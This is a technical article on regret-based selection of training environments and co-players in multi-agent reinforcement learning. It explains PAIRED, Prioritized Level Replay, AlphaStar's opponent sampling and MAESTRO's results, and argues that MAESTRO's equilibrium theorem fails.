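# Choosing training partners by regret: exploitable and exploitative co-players in multi-agent environment design

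## Regret, training environments and training partners

In reinforcement learning, a program called the agent learns by trial and error to collect as much reward as it can. The skills it learns depend heavily on where and with whom it trains. An agent that has only crossed empty rooms tends to fail in a maze, and one that has only played a single opponent may lose to a different one. Some training methods therefore add a second component, the teacher, which chooses what the agent (the student) trains on as it learns. Many of these teachers choose by regret, which is the most reward any policy could have collected in a given situation minus what the student collected there.

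In a game, the situation includes the other players, or co-players. *MAESTRO* (Samvelyan, Khan and colleagues, 2023) introduced the first teacher to pick environment and opponent together by regret, for two-player competitive games. Regret also applies outside competition, so the same rule could pick an agent's teammates or trading partners. The teacher would then keep supplying the partners with whom the student does worst relative to what was possible. These might be skilled partners from whom the student has a lot to learn, or gullible ones whom it has so far failed to exploit.

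### Policies, payoffs and games

A policy is a rule that assigns a probability to each action available to an agent, given what the agent observes. The payoff is the agent's total reward, averaged over chance events and often discounted so that later rewards count for less. With several players, each player's payoff depends on everyone's policies. A player's best response is the policy that gives it the highest payoff when the co-players' policies are held fixed. If every player is playing a best response to the others, the players are in a Nash equilibrium, and none can gain by changing only its own policy. Zhang, Xu and colleagues (2024) define these terms formally in *A Survey on Self-play Methods in Reinforcement Learning*.

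In a zero-sum game, such as chess or two-player poker, the payoffs always add up to zero, so one player's gain is the other's loss. In a shared-reward game, all players receive the same reward, so their only problem is to coordinate. In a mixed-motive game, the players have some interests in common and some in conflict, as drivers do at a junction.

The standard mixed-motive example is the prisoner's dilemma. In the version that Zhang and colleagues give, two suspects each choose whether to confess or to lie. A lone confessor serves 1 year and the other suspect 8; if both confess they serve 7 years each, and if both lie, 2 each. It is easier to work with points to be gained than with years to be served. Write "cooperate" for keeping faith with the other player and "defect" for betraying them, and let the payoffs be as follows, with the row player's first:

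| | Other cooperates | Other defects |
|---|---|---|
| **Cooperate** | 4, 4 | 0, 5 |
| **Defect** | 5, 0 | 1, 1 |

Defecting earns one point more than cooperating whatever the other player does (5 instead of 4, or 1 instead of 0), so it is the best response to either move. In a single round, the only Nash equilibrium is therefore mutual defection, which earns each player 1 point, while mutual cooperation would earn each 4. When the game is repeated, a policy can depend on what the other player did earlier. A best response then has to account for the co-player's reactions, and constant defection may no longer earn the most.

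### Regret and impossible tasks

Let π be the student's policy, θ the settings of the environment (where the walls are, say) and c the co-player's policy. Write V(π, c; θ) for the student's expected payoff. Then

Regret(π; θ, c) = max over π′ of V(π′, c; θ) − V(π, c; θ).

The first term on the right is the payoff of the best response to c in θ. Suppose a student plays a game of tag, worth at most 1 point, against an opponent that hides. On an open field, the student averages 0.7 points and a best response would average 0.8, so regret is 0.1. In an arena full of walls, the student averages 0.2 and a best response would average 0.7, so regret is 0.5. If the opponent is sealed behind an impassable wall, the student scores 0, the lowest of its three scores, but a best response would also score 0, so regret is 0.

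A teacher that minimised the student's payoff would always pick the sealed arena. Dennis, Jaques and colleagues (2020) found in *Emergent Complexity and Zero-shot Transfer via Unsupervised Environment Design* that a program rewarded for the student's failures built mazes with unreachable goals. Every policy does equally badly in such a maze, so the student learns nothing there and its regret is zero. A regret-maximising teacher therefore has no reason to choose it.

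The student's side of this contest is minimax regret, the aim of choosing the policy whose largest regret, over all environments and co-players, is as small as possible:

choose π to minimise [ max over θ and c of Regret(π; θ, c) ].

Dennis and colleagues trace the idea to the statistician Leonard Savage in 1951, and contrast it with Abraham Wald's maximin rule of 1950, which picks the policy whose worst payoff is highest. They give a small single-agent case with two policies and two environments. The regrets follow by subtraction:

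| Policy | Payoff in θ₁ | Payoff in θ₂ | Regret in θ₁ | Regret in θ₂ |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0 | 0 | 100 | 0 |
| B | 100 | −1 | 0 | 1 |

Maximin selects A because its worst case is 0, while B's is −1. This choice gives up 100 points in θ₁ to avoid losing one point in θ₂, where success was impossible. Minimax regret selects B, whose largest regret is 1. Even the best achievable worst-case regret may be above zero, as in this example, because the benchmark can be a different policy for each environment and co-player, while the student has one policy for all of them.

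The same paper proves a more general result for tasks with a clear line between success and failure. The result assumes that payoffs vary less among successes, and less among failures, than the gap between the worst success and the best failure. It also assumes that some policy succeeds wherever success is possible. That policy's regret is always smaller than the gap, while a policy that fails a solvable task has a regret at least as large as the gap. Minimax regret must therefore choose a policy that succeeds wherever success is possible. Maximizing the average payoff over environments does not guarantee this. In another of the paper's examples, a policy that always succeeds averages 75 points and is passed over for policies that average 80.

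### Unsupervised environment design

Dennis and colleagues coined the term "unsupervised environment design" for the general problem of having a program set an environment's free parameters to suit a learning agent. Nobody knows the best response in advance, so their method, PAIRED, uses a second agent's score in its place. It trains three networks together: an adversary that lays out the environment, a protagonist (the student) that tries to solve it, and an antagonist that also tries to solve it and provides the substitute score. The adversary and the antagonist both receive the antagonist's payoff minus the protagonist's as their reward. If the task is impossible, both agents fail and the adversary gets no reward. If the payoff includes a bonus for speed, the adversary gets the most reward from the easiest task that the antagonist can solve and the protagonist cannot, so difficulty tends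 to rise with the student's skill.

In mazes they had not seen in training, PAIRED agents solved a hand-designed labyrinth in 40% of trials and a harder maze in 18%. Agents trained against a payoff-minimising adversary solved them in 10% and 0% of trials, and agents trained on random layouts solved neither. In a second experiment, the adversary applied forces to the joints of a simulated hopping robot. Once the experimenters lifted the limits on those forces, the payoff-minimising adversary drove the robot's reward to zero and kept it there, while the task stayed feasible under PAIRED. If training reaches a Nash equilibrium in which the adversary and antagonist jointly play a best response, the protagonist's policy is provably a minimax-regret policy, but training is not guaranteed to reach such an equilibrium.

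Using the antagonist as a stand-in for the best response is also a weakness. *Replay-Guided Adversarial Environment Design* (Jiang, Dennis and colleagues, 2021) tested PAIRED on a car-racing game and found that the adversary often produced simple tracks that happened to favour the antagonist. The adversary can thus be rewarded for a gap between the two agents without challenging the student much. Regret estimates for training partners, like those for mazes, are only as good as the comparison they are based on.

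Prioritized Level Replay instead generates levels at random, scores each one the student has visited, and returns more often to those with high scores. In the original version (Jiang, Grefenstette and Rocktäschel, 2020, *Prioritized Level Replay*), the score was the average size of the errors in the student's predictions of future reward. On a level at the edge of its ability, the student sometimes wins and sometimes loses, so its predictions are often wrong. On a level it always fails, it soon learns to predict failure, and the score drops. The method also reserves some draws for levels it has not revisited lately, because their scores become outdated as the student learns. It improved performance on unseen levels in 10 of the 16 video games in the Procgen benchmark.

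The method at first had no guarantee like PAIRED's because it scored levels by prediction error rather than regret. Jiang, Dennis and colleagues supplied one by replacing the error score with an estimate of regret and, counterintuitively, by no longer training the student on fresh random levels. The student plays those levels only so that the method can score them, and learns only from replayed levels. Training on fresh levels would pull the student towards policies that do well on random levels. If regret is measured correctly, these changes guarantee that the student has a minimax-regret policy at equilibrium, as in PAIRED.

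Regret remains hard to measure correctly. Mead, Lacerda and colleagues (2026), in *Improving Regret Approximation for Unsupervised Dynamic Environment Generation*, examine the two usual estimates. One averages the amounts by which the student did better than it had predicted, and the other compares the best payoff the student has had on a level with what it now expects. Both give low scores to impossible levels, but for a reason that also makes them favour levels the student already solves most of the time. Mead and colleagues propose an estimate that gives more weight to results that were worse than predicted, but it can give an impossible level a high score if the student's prediction is too optimistic. They correct this by setting the score to zero for any level the student has never solved. A competing approach ranks levels by p(1 − p) instead of regret, where p is the student's success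 rate. This score is highest for levels the student solves half the time.

Researchers have since extended the idea from mazes to language models. *SPADE* (Liu, Yu and colleagues, 2026) describes a system in which a single model writes training environments as computer programs, attaches a hint to each, and then tries to solve them. The system estimates regret as the model's average score with the hint minus its average score without it. On one generated task, the hint raised the average score from 0.00 to 1.00, a regret of 1. On another, it raised the score from 0.30 to 0.65, a regret of 0.35. Estimated regret is zero both for tasks the model has mastered and for tasks it can't solve even with the hint. In the version they trained, though, regret makes up only 40% of the model's reward for designing environments. The other 60% rewards environments in which the model succeeds about half the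 time.

### Choosing opponents

Methods for choosing opponents developed separately, mostly in competitive games. The simplest is self-play, in which an agent plays against the latest version of itself. This keeps the opponent about as strong as the agent, which works well in games where strategies can be ranked from weakest to strongest. But many games contain cycles, as in rock-paper-scissors, where A beats B, B beats C and C beats A. An agent in self-play can go round such a cycle indefinitely, forgetting how to beat earlier opponents.

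Fictitious self-play counters the forgetting by saving frozen copies of the agent at intervals and drawing opponents from all of them with equal probability. Vinyals, Babuschkin and colleagues state in *Grandmaster level in StarCraft II using multi-agent reinforcement learning* that the resulting mixture of policies converges to a Nash equilibrium in two-player zero-sum games. They also point out that this method wastes many games on old copies that the agent now beats almost every time.

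Their remedy for AlphaStar, DeepMind's agent for the strategy game StarCraft II, was prioritised fictitious self-play. If the agent beats a frozen copy with probability x, the chance of drawing that copy is proportional to a weight f(x). The default is f(x) = (1 − x) raised to some positive power, which favours the copies that beat the agent. The alternative, f(x) = x(1 − x), favours copies near the agent's own level, and is the same expression as the p(1 − p) score for levels. With three saved copies that the agent beats 90%, 50% and 10% of the time, the rules divide its games like this:

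| Rule | Copy it beats 90% of the time | 50% | 10% |
|---|---|---|---|
| Uniform (fictitious self-play) | 33% | 33% | 33% |
| f(x) = (1 − x)² | 1% | 23% | 76% |
| f(x) = x(1 − x) | 21% | 58% | 21% |

AlphaStar's main agents spent 35% of their games on self-play and 50% on prioritised play against all past players. The remaining 15% went mostly to opponents they had forgotten how to beat and to "exploiters", agents trained to find weaknesses in the main agents' play. In a smaller comparison, self-play alone produced a highly rated agent that was more prone to forgetting, measured by its lowest win rate against its own past versions. *FootsiesGym* (2026), a benchmark built on a fighting game, still uses the scheme for some agents, which play 80% of their games against their current selves and the rest against saved copies, more often those they lose to.

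Vinyals and colleagues describe the (1 − x) weighting as a smooth approximation to maximin. Like a payoff-minimising teacher, it would give the most weight to an opponent that no policy could beat, even though regret against that opponent would be zero. They noted that an agent can waste games on opponents far too strong for it, and they used x(1 − x) for agents that were struggling. Weighting by (1 − x) is closer to weighting by regret when the opponents are frozen copies. In a symmetric zero-sum game, the student could always break even on average by playing exactly as the copy does, so a copy that keeps winning is evidence of real regret. In a mixed-motive game, low payoffs against a partner don't necessarily imply regret. Against a player who always defects in the prisoner's dilemma, for example, the best response is to copy the partner, which earns only 1 point a round.

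## How MAESTRO chooses environments and opponents together

How hard an opponent is to beat often depends on where the game takes place. In an arena with nothing to hide behind, the most difficult opponent may be one that attacks head-on, while winding hallways may suit a defensive one. A teacher that ranks arenas and opponents separately can miss such combinations. Samvelyan and colleagues illustrate the problem with an invented game of three opponents and four environments, in which each cell gives the student's regret:

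| Opponent | θ₁ | θ₂ | θ₃ | θ₄ | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| **A** | 0.6 | 0.1 | 0.4 | 0.2 | 0.325 |
| **B** | 0.1 | 0.5 | 0.4 | 0.3 | 0.325 |
| **C** | 0.2 | 0.4 | 0.4 | 0.4 | 0.35 |
| **Average** | 0.30 | 0.33 | 0.40 | 0.30 | |

θ₃ has the highest average regret among the environments, and C has the highest among the opponents. Choosing each separately therefore gives the pair (θ₃, C), on which the student's regret is 0.4. Comparing all twelve cells instead gives (θ₁, A), with a regret of 0.6. θ₁ and A each tie for the lowest average in their group, because the student does very badly only when the two are combined.

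### The training loop

MAESTRO stands for "Multi-Agent Environment Design Strategist for Open-Ended Learning". In a 2022 version of the paper, Samvelyan and colleagues expanded it as "Multi-Agent Environment-Space Response Oracles". The older name resembles that of policy-space response oracles, a general framework that trains each new policy as a best response to a mixture of earlier ones. MAESTRO applies that idea to pairs of policies and environments.

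The student's opponents are frozen copies of itself, saved at intervals during training. Each copy has its own buffer, a list of the environments in which the student has shown the most regret against that particular copy. In the published experiments a buffer held up to 1,000 environments. Each episode then runs as follows:

1. The teacher compares the single highest regret in each buffer. The copy with the top figure gets most of the weight in a random draw for the opponent, and every other copy keeps a small minimum chance.
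2. A second draw decides between replaying and exploring. With probability p (0.5 in the experiments), the teacher takes an environment from the chosen copy's buffer, favouring those with high regret and those it has not used lately. Otherwise it generates a new environment at random.
3. The student plays the chosen copy in that environment. It learns from the episode only if the environment came from the buffer.
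4. The teacher estimates the student's regret and updates that copy's buffer, which keeps only the highest-scoring environments.

After many such episodes, the current student is copied, frozen and added to the population with an empty buffer.

The third step comes from the modified version of Prioritized Level Replay, which likewise uses fresh levels only for scoring. MAESTRO introduces the first step, which concentrates training heavily on the copy with the highest regret. With N copies and a setting λ, that copy gets a probability of [N − λ(N − 1)]/N, and each of the others gets λ/N. Samvelyan and colleagues set λ to 0.1, so with three copies the top one receives 93% of the games and the other two about 3% each. In the earlier example with three copies, AlphaStar's (1 − x)² rule gave the hardest opponent 76%. As MAESTRO's population grows, the top copy's share falls towards a limit of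 90%.

Suppose each opponent's buffer holds its row of the table. The highest entries are 0.6 for A, 0.5 for B and 0.4 for C, so the student plays A in about 93% of episodes. C has the highest average but is now rarely chosen, because its maximum is the lowest. If practice lowers the student's regret against A in θ₁ to 0.3 and leaves the other cells unchanged, A's highest entry becomes 0.4, and the student plays B most often because of B's 0.5 in θ₂. The opponent and the environment thus change together as the student moves from one weakness to the next.

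The minimum chance is also the only way a new copy can be chosen for its first games, because it has no stored regret yet. Once one of its environments scores higher than any in the other buffers, that copy becomes the favoured opponent.

If there is only one environment, MAESTRO chooses only the opponent. It then becomes a form of prioritised fictitious self-play that weights opponents by estimated regret instead of by how often they win.

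### Why the opponents are frozen

Each stored regret score is measured against a particular opponent. If Prioritized Level Replay is combined with ordinary self-play, the opponent changes every time the student learns, so a maze's high score from an hour ago may be a poor guide to how the student would do there against its current self. MAESTRO avoids this by freezing each copy of the student and giving it a separate buffer, so that a score measured against one copy is never used for another.

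Scores still become outdated because the student changes. Once it has learned to handle a maze, its regret there will be lower than the score in the buffer. Replaying the maze corrects the score, which is one reason for the teacher to return to environments it has not used for a while. With frozen opponents, only the student changes, whereas in self-play both players do. Freezing also keeps old opponents available, which helps prevent the student from cycling through the same strategies, and it takes little compute because only one policy is ever in training.

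MAESTRO's co-players are frozen copies of the student, saved while it was learning to maximise its own payoff. The teacher later uses regret to choose among these copies, but none of them was trained to raise the student's regret. PAIRED's adversary, by contrast, receives the estimated regret as its reward and learns to increase it. The MAESTRO paper's equilibrium theorem treats the co-players as if they had evolved to do as well as possible against the student, but no step of the algorithm makes them do so.

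The teacher can pick out an earlier version of the student that was reckless, timid or unusually good in corridors, but it cannot invent an opponent with a flaw or trick the student never had. It may also have few copies to choose from. For fictitious self-play, the paper lists one saved copy every 8,000 updates in the first of its two test games and every 400 in the second. At those intervals, full training runs of 40,000 and 4,500 updates would produce only about five and eleven copies, respectively.

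### Results in LaserTag and MultiCarRacing

LaserTag is a grid game in which two agents try to shoot each other with light beams. Each agent sees only the five-by-five block of squares in front of it, and can turn left or right, move forward, shoot or do nothing. A hit ends the game, giving the shooter 1 point and the other agent −1. If time runs out, both score 0. Training arenas vary at random from 5 to 15 squares a side, with walls on up to half of the squares, and some have no route between the agents.

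In MultiCarRacing, two agents race cars around a track, which they see in images from above. They control steering, acceleration and braking continuously, and can push or block each other. For training, the generator draws each track as a smooth loop based on 12 random points.

Samvelyan and colleagues compared MAESTRO with six alternatives that choose environments and opponents independently. Each alternative combined one of two ways of choosing environments (at random or with Prioritized Level Replay) with one of three ways of choosing opponents (self-play, fictitious self-play or prioritised fictitious self-play). They trained each method from 10 random starting points (seeds) in LaserTag and 5 in MultiCarRacing. Training lasted about 1 billion steps in LaserTag and 40 million in MultiCarRacing, according to Samvelyan's doctoral thesis, *Robust Agents in Open-Ended Worlds* (2024), which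 includes this work.

The tests used 13 LaserTag arenas and 21 tracks modelled on Formula 1 circuits, all designed by people and not seen by any agent in training. Agents from every method played agents from every other method, with five games in each environment for every pairing of seeds. This gave 6,500 games for each pair of methods in LaserTag and 2,625 in MultiCarRacing.

MAESTRO had the highest average score in both games. In LaserTag, methods based on self-play led early on before MAESTRO overtook them. The margins were modest. In Samvelyan and colleagues' charts, average scores at the end of training range from about −0.1 to 0.1. Winning every game would score 1, and a score of 0.1 means winning about 10 percentage points more games than one loses. In MultiCarRacing, MAESTRO's agents beat those trained with each alternative method over the tracks as a whole, and spent less time off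 the road. Methods using Prioritized Level Replay also did better there than methods using random tracks, so part of the benefit comes from choosing environments well, whatever the opponent.

These tournaments measure how well an agent does against agents trained with similar methods. They did not include an opponent trained to find weaknesses in MAESTRO's agents, as AlphaStar's exploiters were for its main agents. A high average is therefore good evidence of general skill but weaker evidence of worst-case performance, which minimax regret is supposed to improve.

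A second test compared MAESTRO's agents with specialists, each trained in a single environment for as many updates as MAESTRO. The two competed in the specialists' training environments, four LaserTag arenas and three Formula 1 tracks. MAESTRO's agents won on average, though they had never seen these environments. Neither side had met its opponent before. Samvelyan and colleagues attribute the result to MAESTRO's varied training, which prepared its agents for unfamiliar opponents as well as unfamiliar environments.

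#### What the teacher chose

To see whether real training resembles the invented table, Samvelyan and colleagues estimated a student's regret at the end of training against every copy in its population, in 16 random environments. In both games, combining the environment with the highest average regret and the opponent with the highest average regret did not give the pair with the highest regret. The mismatch in the 0.4 against 0.6 example therefore occurs in practice, although this comparison doesn't show how much the missed regret matters for learning.

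The chosen environments also changed during training. In LaserTag, the proportion of wall in the arenas rose. The charts cover a range from about 24% to 34%, and random arenas would average 25%. Arena size first grew, as the teacher challenged the student's navigation, then shrank after more skilful opponents joined the population, probably because two agents in a large maze can spend much of the game without meeting. In a small, dense maze, the student has to navigate and fight at the same time, and it has more to lose from doing either badly against a skilled opponent. Methods based on Prioritized Level Replay also moved towards dense walls, but they did not shrink the arenas as much.

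MultiCarRacing showed a similar pattern. MAESTRO favoured tracks with many indentations but gradually made their turns less sharp, which may leave more stretches where the cars can compete directly. In both games, then, the opponents influenced which environments looked worth training on.

#### Testing the choice of opponent

MAESTRO differs from the six alternatives in several ways at once, so those comparisons can't show whether choosing opponents by regret helps. Samvelyan and colleagues tested two variants in LaserTag that differ from MAESTRO only in how they choose the opponent. One picks a copy at random, and the other favours copies that often beat the student, as AlphaStar's rule does. Over 10 seeds, MAESTRO learned faster than both variants and ended up more robust.

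The win-rate variant is the more informative of the two. Its rule is related to MAESTRO's, since frequent losses to a frozen copy are a sign of regret, but the two rules can pick different copies. A win rate is an average over the environments in which the student and the copy have recently played. MAESTRO goes by the worst single environment, so it can pick a copy that the student usually beats but handles badly in one kind of maze. That difference may explain the result, although the experiment compares only final performance and speed of learning.

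These results also depend on estimated regret. In LaserTag, Samvelyan and colleagues used the estimate based on the student's best past payoff, and in MultiCarRacing they used the one based on better-than-predicted results. *Dreaming in Code for Curriculum Learning in Open-Ended Worlds* (2026) cites work from 2024 in which both estimates correlated poorly with the p(1 − p) score for levels. MAESTRO's success is therefore evidence for these estimates in these two games. It is less clear that picking pairs by exact regret would have had the same effect.

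#### A race that is not zero-sum

Unlike LaserTag, MultiCarRacing is not strictly zero-sum. Its track is divided into n tiles, and the first car to reach a tile earns 1,000/n points while the second earns 500/n. Together, the cars earn 1,500 points from tiles if both cover the whole track, but only 1,000 if one completes the lap while the other is stuck at the start. Both cars also lose 0.1 points at every step, and the race ends for both if either leaves the map.

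The cars therefore have some interests in common. Each would rather reach a tile first, but neither gains from a crash that ends the race while both are still collecting points. The paper's equilibrium theorem covers only two-player zero-sum games, so it does not strictly apply here, but the experiment shows that the method can still work when payoffs depart somewhat from zero-sum. The experiment provides little evidence about cooperation, since the cars still compete for every tile and Samvelyan and colleagues counted the car with more points as the winner.

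### Extensions beyond competition

The formal framework in the MAESTRO paper covers any number of players and any mixture of cooperation and competition, but its algorithm and experiments cover only two-player contests. Samvelyan and colleagues leave larger groups, cooperative games and mixed games to future work, and Samvelyan's October 2024 thesis still lists them as future work.

The same thesis does apply regret to a game with teammates, but to test a finished agent, TiZero, which plays eleven-a-side simulated football. A search program altered the starting positions of the players and the ball, looking for positions where some other policy would do better against TiZero than TiZero does against itself. It searched 160 regions of the pitch to find many kinds of failure. In some of the positions it found, TiZero passed to players who were clearly offside, shot into its own goal, or failed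 to stop an opponent who ran slowly with the ball. Weaker policies handled some of these positions better. Regret was measured for a whole team against a rival team, and nobody trained an agent on the positions, so the exercise doesn't show how regret would work as a rule for choosing teammates.

*Automatic Curriculum Design for Zero-Shot Human-AI Coordination* (You, Ha and colleagues, 2025) presents the closest thing to a cooperative version of MAESTRO. They used Overcooked, a game in which two cooks share a kitchen and a reward for each soup they serve. They kept MAESTRO's frozen copies and separate buffers, but their teacher looks for the pair of partner and kitchen with the lowest payoff instead of the highest regret.

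They trained on 6,000 generated kitchens and tested on five new ones, with three seeds per method. The test partner was a program tuned to imitate human players. Their low-payoff method earned more than MAESTRO, Prioritized Level Replay and random kitchens in all five. When agents from different methods played together, MAESTRO and Prioritized Level Replay did worse than training on random kitchens. In a test with 20 people, the low-payoff method outperformed the others in all but the hardest of the five kitchens, and participants overall rated it the most collaborative partner.

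When two players share a reward, the student's regret with a partner is the reward the team loses because the student did not play its best response to that partner. Failing to coordinate is one way to lose that reward. The definition therefore doesn't support the conclusion of You et al. that regret is unsuitable for cooperation because it measures the loss from a suboptimal decision without considering coordination. The problem is more likely their estimate of regret. Their version of MAESTRO scored kitchens by how far results exceeded the student's predictions, and its first buffer increasingly filled with easy kitchens as training went on. This fits the criticism by Mead et al. that current regret estimates fail to identify challenging levels. The experiment is good evidence against using this estimate in Overcooked, but much weaker evidence against regret itself.

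The low-payoff rule also worked better because a program checked that the cooks could reach everything they needed before a kitchen entered the training set. This removed the impossible tasks that usually make a payoff-minimising teacher fail. You et al. acknowledge that their rule can still choose pairs too difficult to learn from, and they suggest looking for a score that favours learnable ones. They also point out that a population of the student's past selves lacks variety. This may matter more in cooperation than in competition, because a person in the kitchen may have habits that no earlier version of the student had.

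No published work appears to extend MAESTRO to mixed-motive games, where an agent might gain from cooperating with its partner, exploiting it, or both.

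## Does high regret pick opponents that can be exploited?

A student can have high regret against an opponent because the opponent makes mistakes that the student fails to punish, or because the student plays badly. In a zero-sum game, simple algebra separates these two causes and shows that a teacher using exact regret seeks out exploitable opponents, sometimes sacrificing sound play. But the regret estimates that MAESTRO uses can favour quite different opponents.

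### The two parts of regret

A two-player zero-sum game has a value, which is the payoff the student can guarantee itself against any opponent by playing as well as possible. A sound opponent can hold the student to exactly that payoff. Write v(θ) for the value of the game in environment θ. Subtracting v(θ) from the definition of regret and adding it back gives

Regret(π; θ, c) = [ max over π′ of V(π′, c; θ) − v(θ) ] + [ v(θ) − V(π, c; θ) ].

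The first bracket is the opponent's exploitability, which is how much more than the value v(θ) a best response would earn against it. This is never negative, because the student can always play the policy that guarantees v(θ). The second bracket is the student's shortfall, which is how much less than the value the student earns. It is negative when the student earns more than the value.

In rock-paper-scissors, with 1 point for a win and −1 for a loss, the value of the game is 0. An opponent that always plays rock has an exploitability of 1, since a best response wins every round. A student that picks its moves at random earns 0 against this opponent, so its shortfall is 0 and its regret is 1. A student that always plays scissors loses every round, so its shortfall is 1 and its regret is 2. If the opponent instead plays each move with probability 1/3, every policy earns 0, so both students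 have zero regret, even though the one that always plays scissors has an obvious weakness.

A strong opponent can still be exploitable. Samvelyan cites work in which specially trained programs won more than 97% of their games against KataGo, a leading Go program, even though amateurs easily beat those programs. If the game is otherwise even, and a win is worth 1 and a loss −1, KataGo's exploitability is at least 0.94. An ordinary amateur who always loses to KataGo would have a regret of at least 1.94 against it, of which 1 is shortfall. The total regret doesn't show whether the amateur should learn better Go or the special trick.

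Because exploitability is never negative, the shortfall can't be larger than the regret. A student whose regret is at most r against every opponent therefore always earns at least v(θ) − r. If r were zero, the student would have a Nash equilibrium policy that also took full advantage of every opponent's mistakes. In many games no single policy can do both, so the minimax-regret policy is a compromise.

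### A choice between gambling and playing safe

Suppose the student plays one round in which it can gamble or play safe. Its opponent either blunders or plays soundly, and the student has to choose without knowing which. The student gains, and the opponent loses, the following amounts:

| | Blunderer | Sound opponent |
|---|---|---|
| **Gamble** | 4 | 0 |
| **Play safe** | 2 | 1 |

The opponent does better by playing soundly whatever the student does, and the student's best response to sound play is to play safe, so the value of the game is 1. A best response earns 4 against the blunderer and 1 against the sound opponent, so their exploitabilities are 3 and 0.

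Always playing safe is a Nash equilibrium policy, and against the blunderer it already earns the student more than the value of the game. But the student's regret is 3 − 1 = 2 against the blunderer and 0 against the sound opponent, so a regret-maximising teacher would pick the blunderer, and the student would learn to gamble. Once the student gambles every time, its regret is 0 against the blunderer and 1 against the sound opponent, so the teacher switches to the sound opponent.

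The two pressures balance at a particular mixture. If the student gambles with probability q, its regret is 2(1 − q) against the blunderer and q against the sound opponent. The larger of the two is smallest when they are equal, at q = 2/3. The table compares this minimax-regret student with the two simpler ones:

| Student | Payoff against blunderer | Payoff against sound opponent | Largest regret |
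|---|---|---|---|
| Always gambles | 4 | 0 | 1 |
| Always plays safe | 2 | 1 | 2 |
| Gambles two thirds of the time | 3⅓ | ⅓ | ⅔ |

Minimax regret thus teaches the student to exploit blunders but also makes it exploitable. A sound opponent now holds it to 1/3, when it could have guaranteed itself 1 by playing safe. The minimax-regret student earns more on average than the safe one if more than a third of the opponents it meets blunder, and less if fewer do.

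Samvelyan defends minimax regret by arguing that it gives consistent performance and avoids catastrophic failure in some settings. In this game, that holds only if performance means the gap to the best attainable payoff, which is never more than 2/3. The minimax-regret student's worst payoff is 1/3, while the safe student's is 1.

The conflict shrinks if the student can recognise its opponent in time. Suppose the game lasts ten rounds and each opponent either blunders every round or never blunders. The student can gamble with probability 2/3 in the first round, see what the opponent does, and play the best response in the other nine. Its largest regret is then 2/3 for the whole match instead of 2/3 per round. An opponent that changes its habits could still mislead it. MAESTRO's LaserTag agent has a memory that could let it adapt this way within an episode, while its racing agent sees only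 the last few frames.

### MAESTRO's equilibrium theorem

The game above conflicts with Theorem 1, the main theoretical result in Samvelyan and colleagues' MAESTRO paper. The theorem concerns a modified game in which the opponent knows the settings of the environment in advance and the student has only its usual observations. According to the theorem, if training in a two-player zero-sum game reaches an equilibrium between student and teacher, the student is playing its part in a Bayesian Nash equilibrium of the modified game, over a set of environments that maximises regret. In such an equilibrium, each player's policy is a best response to the other's, given what each of them knows.

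Corollary 1 applies to games in which both players can observe everything. In these games, the opponent's advance knowledge gives it no advantage, and under the corollary the student plays a Nash equilibrium policy in every environment the teacher uses.

The proof starts from two conditions that define the equilibrium between student and teacher:

1. The student's policy earns the highest average payoff over the environments and opponents that the teacher picks.
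2. The teacher's choice of environments and opponents gives the highest average regret.

The student's half of the theorem follows directly from the first condition. The other half requires each opponent to be a best response to the student. According to the proof, the teacher can choose the opponent separately once the environment is fixed, so an opponent that maximises regret must be a best response.

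This last step is where the proof fails. With the environment fixed, the teacher is maximising

[ max over π′ of V(π′, c; θ) ] − V(π, c; θ).

The first term depends on c. It is 4 for the blunderer and 1 for the sound opponent, so the teacher may pick an opponent that loses more than it has to. If the first term were the same for every opponent, the teacher would pick the one that minimised the student's payoff. In a zero-sum game, that opponent is a best response to the student.

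The gambling game has one environment, and nothing in it is hidden except the opponent's choice. At the only equilibrium between student and teacher, the student gambles two thirds of the time and the teacher supplies the blunderer one third of the time, whereas the corollary predicts that the student will always play safe. Against that mixture, gambling and playing safe both earn 4/3 on average, so the student can't improve. Its regret is 2/3 against either opponent, so the teacher can't increase it. But an opponent trying to win would never blunder, because sound play would lower the student's payoff from 4/3 to 1/3. The teacher's mixture is therefore not a best response and the student's policy is not a Nash equilibrium policy, so both the theorem and the corollary are false as stated.

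The regret here arises because the teacher switches between two opponents. The student has to act before it knows which one it faces, but it is compared with a benchmark fitted to each opponent separately. A single opponent that blundered at random a third of the time would cause no regret, because even a best response would earn only 4/3 against it.

The minimax-regret guarantee still holds. The benchmark doesn't depend on the student's policy, so when the student maximises its payoff against the teacher's mixture, it also minimises its average regret. The student and teacher are therefore playing a zero-sum game over regret, and at equilibrium the student has a minimax-regret policy. This is true whether or not the underlying game is zero-sum, but it doesn't guarantee that the student plays a Nash equilibrium of that game.

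The theorem holds again if we also assume that every opponent plays to win. In each environment the teacher uses, the opponent must be a best response to the current student, and the teacher must use regret only to choose among environments. This rules out the blunderer in the example, so the student learns to play safe. Sound opponents would not be enough. In rock-paper-scissors, a student that always plays scissors has no regret against an opponent that plays each move a third of the time, and only an opponent that tries to beat the student would expose this weakness.

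Samvelyan and colleagues come close to making this assumption when they treat the co-players as having evolved to beat the student. But they use this only to justify the opponent's knowledge of the environment, and do not list it as a premise of their proof. AlphaStar's exploiters would come closer to satisfying the assumption than MAESTRO's frozen copies do.

Frozen copies do help in one special case, when a student plays its own exact copy in a symmetric zero-sum game. The student earns 0 on average, so its shortfall is 0 and its regret equals the copy's exploitability, which is also the student's own. If that regret were zero, the student would have a Nash equilibrium policy. However, MAESTRO's teacher has to choose between this copy and older ones, some of which may make mistakes that reward risky play.

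Samvelyan's thesis repeats the theorem, the corollary and the proof, including the step that fails. Neither the thesis nor the original paper establishes when training would reach an equilibrium. The tournament results don't depend on the theorem.

### What the estimates would choose

So far the teacher has known the student's exact regret. MAESTRO has to estimate it, using the same two scores as Prioritized Level Replay. Let V(s_t) be the student's prediction, at step t of an episode of T steps, of the payoff still to come. The first score is Maximum Monte Carlo, or MaxMC:

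MaxMC = average over t of [ R_max − V(s_t) ],

where R_max is the highest payoff the student has ever had in that environment. The second is positive value loss, or PVL:

PVL = average over t of max(A_t, 0).

A_t is a weighted sum of the student's prediction errors from step t onwards, with less weight on later ones. The error at step k is r_k + γV(s_{k+1}) − V(s_k), where r_k is the reward at that step and γ is the discount on future rewards. A_t is positive when the outcome was better than predicted.

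Samvelyan describes PVL as significantly biased, because it estimates the achievable return from the student's current policy, which may be poor. MaxMC reduces this bias by using a return the student has actually achieved. MAESTRO used MaxMC for LaserTag, where rewards come only at the end, and PVL for MultiCarRacing, where they come throughout, because each had worked well with that kind of reward in single-agent tasks.

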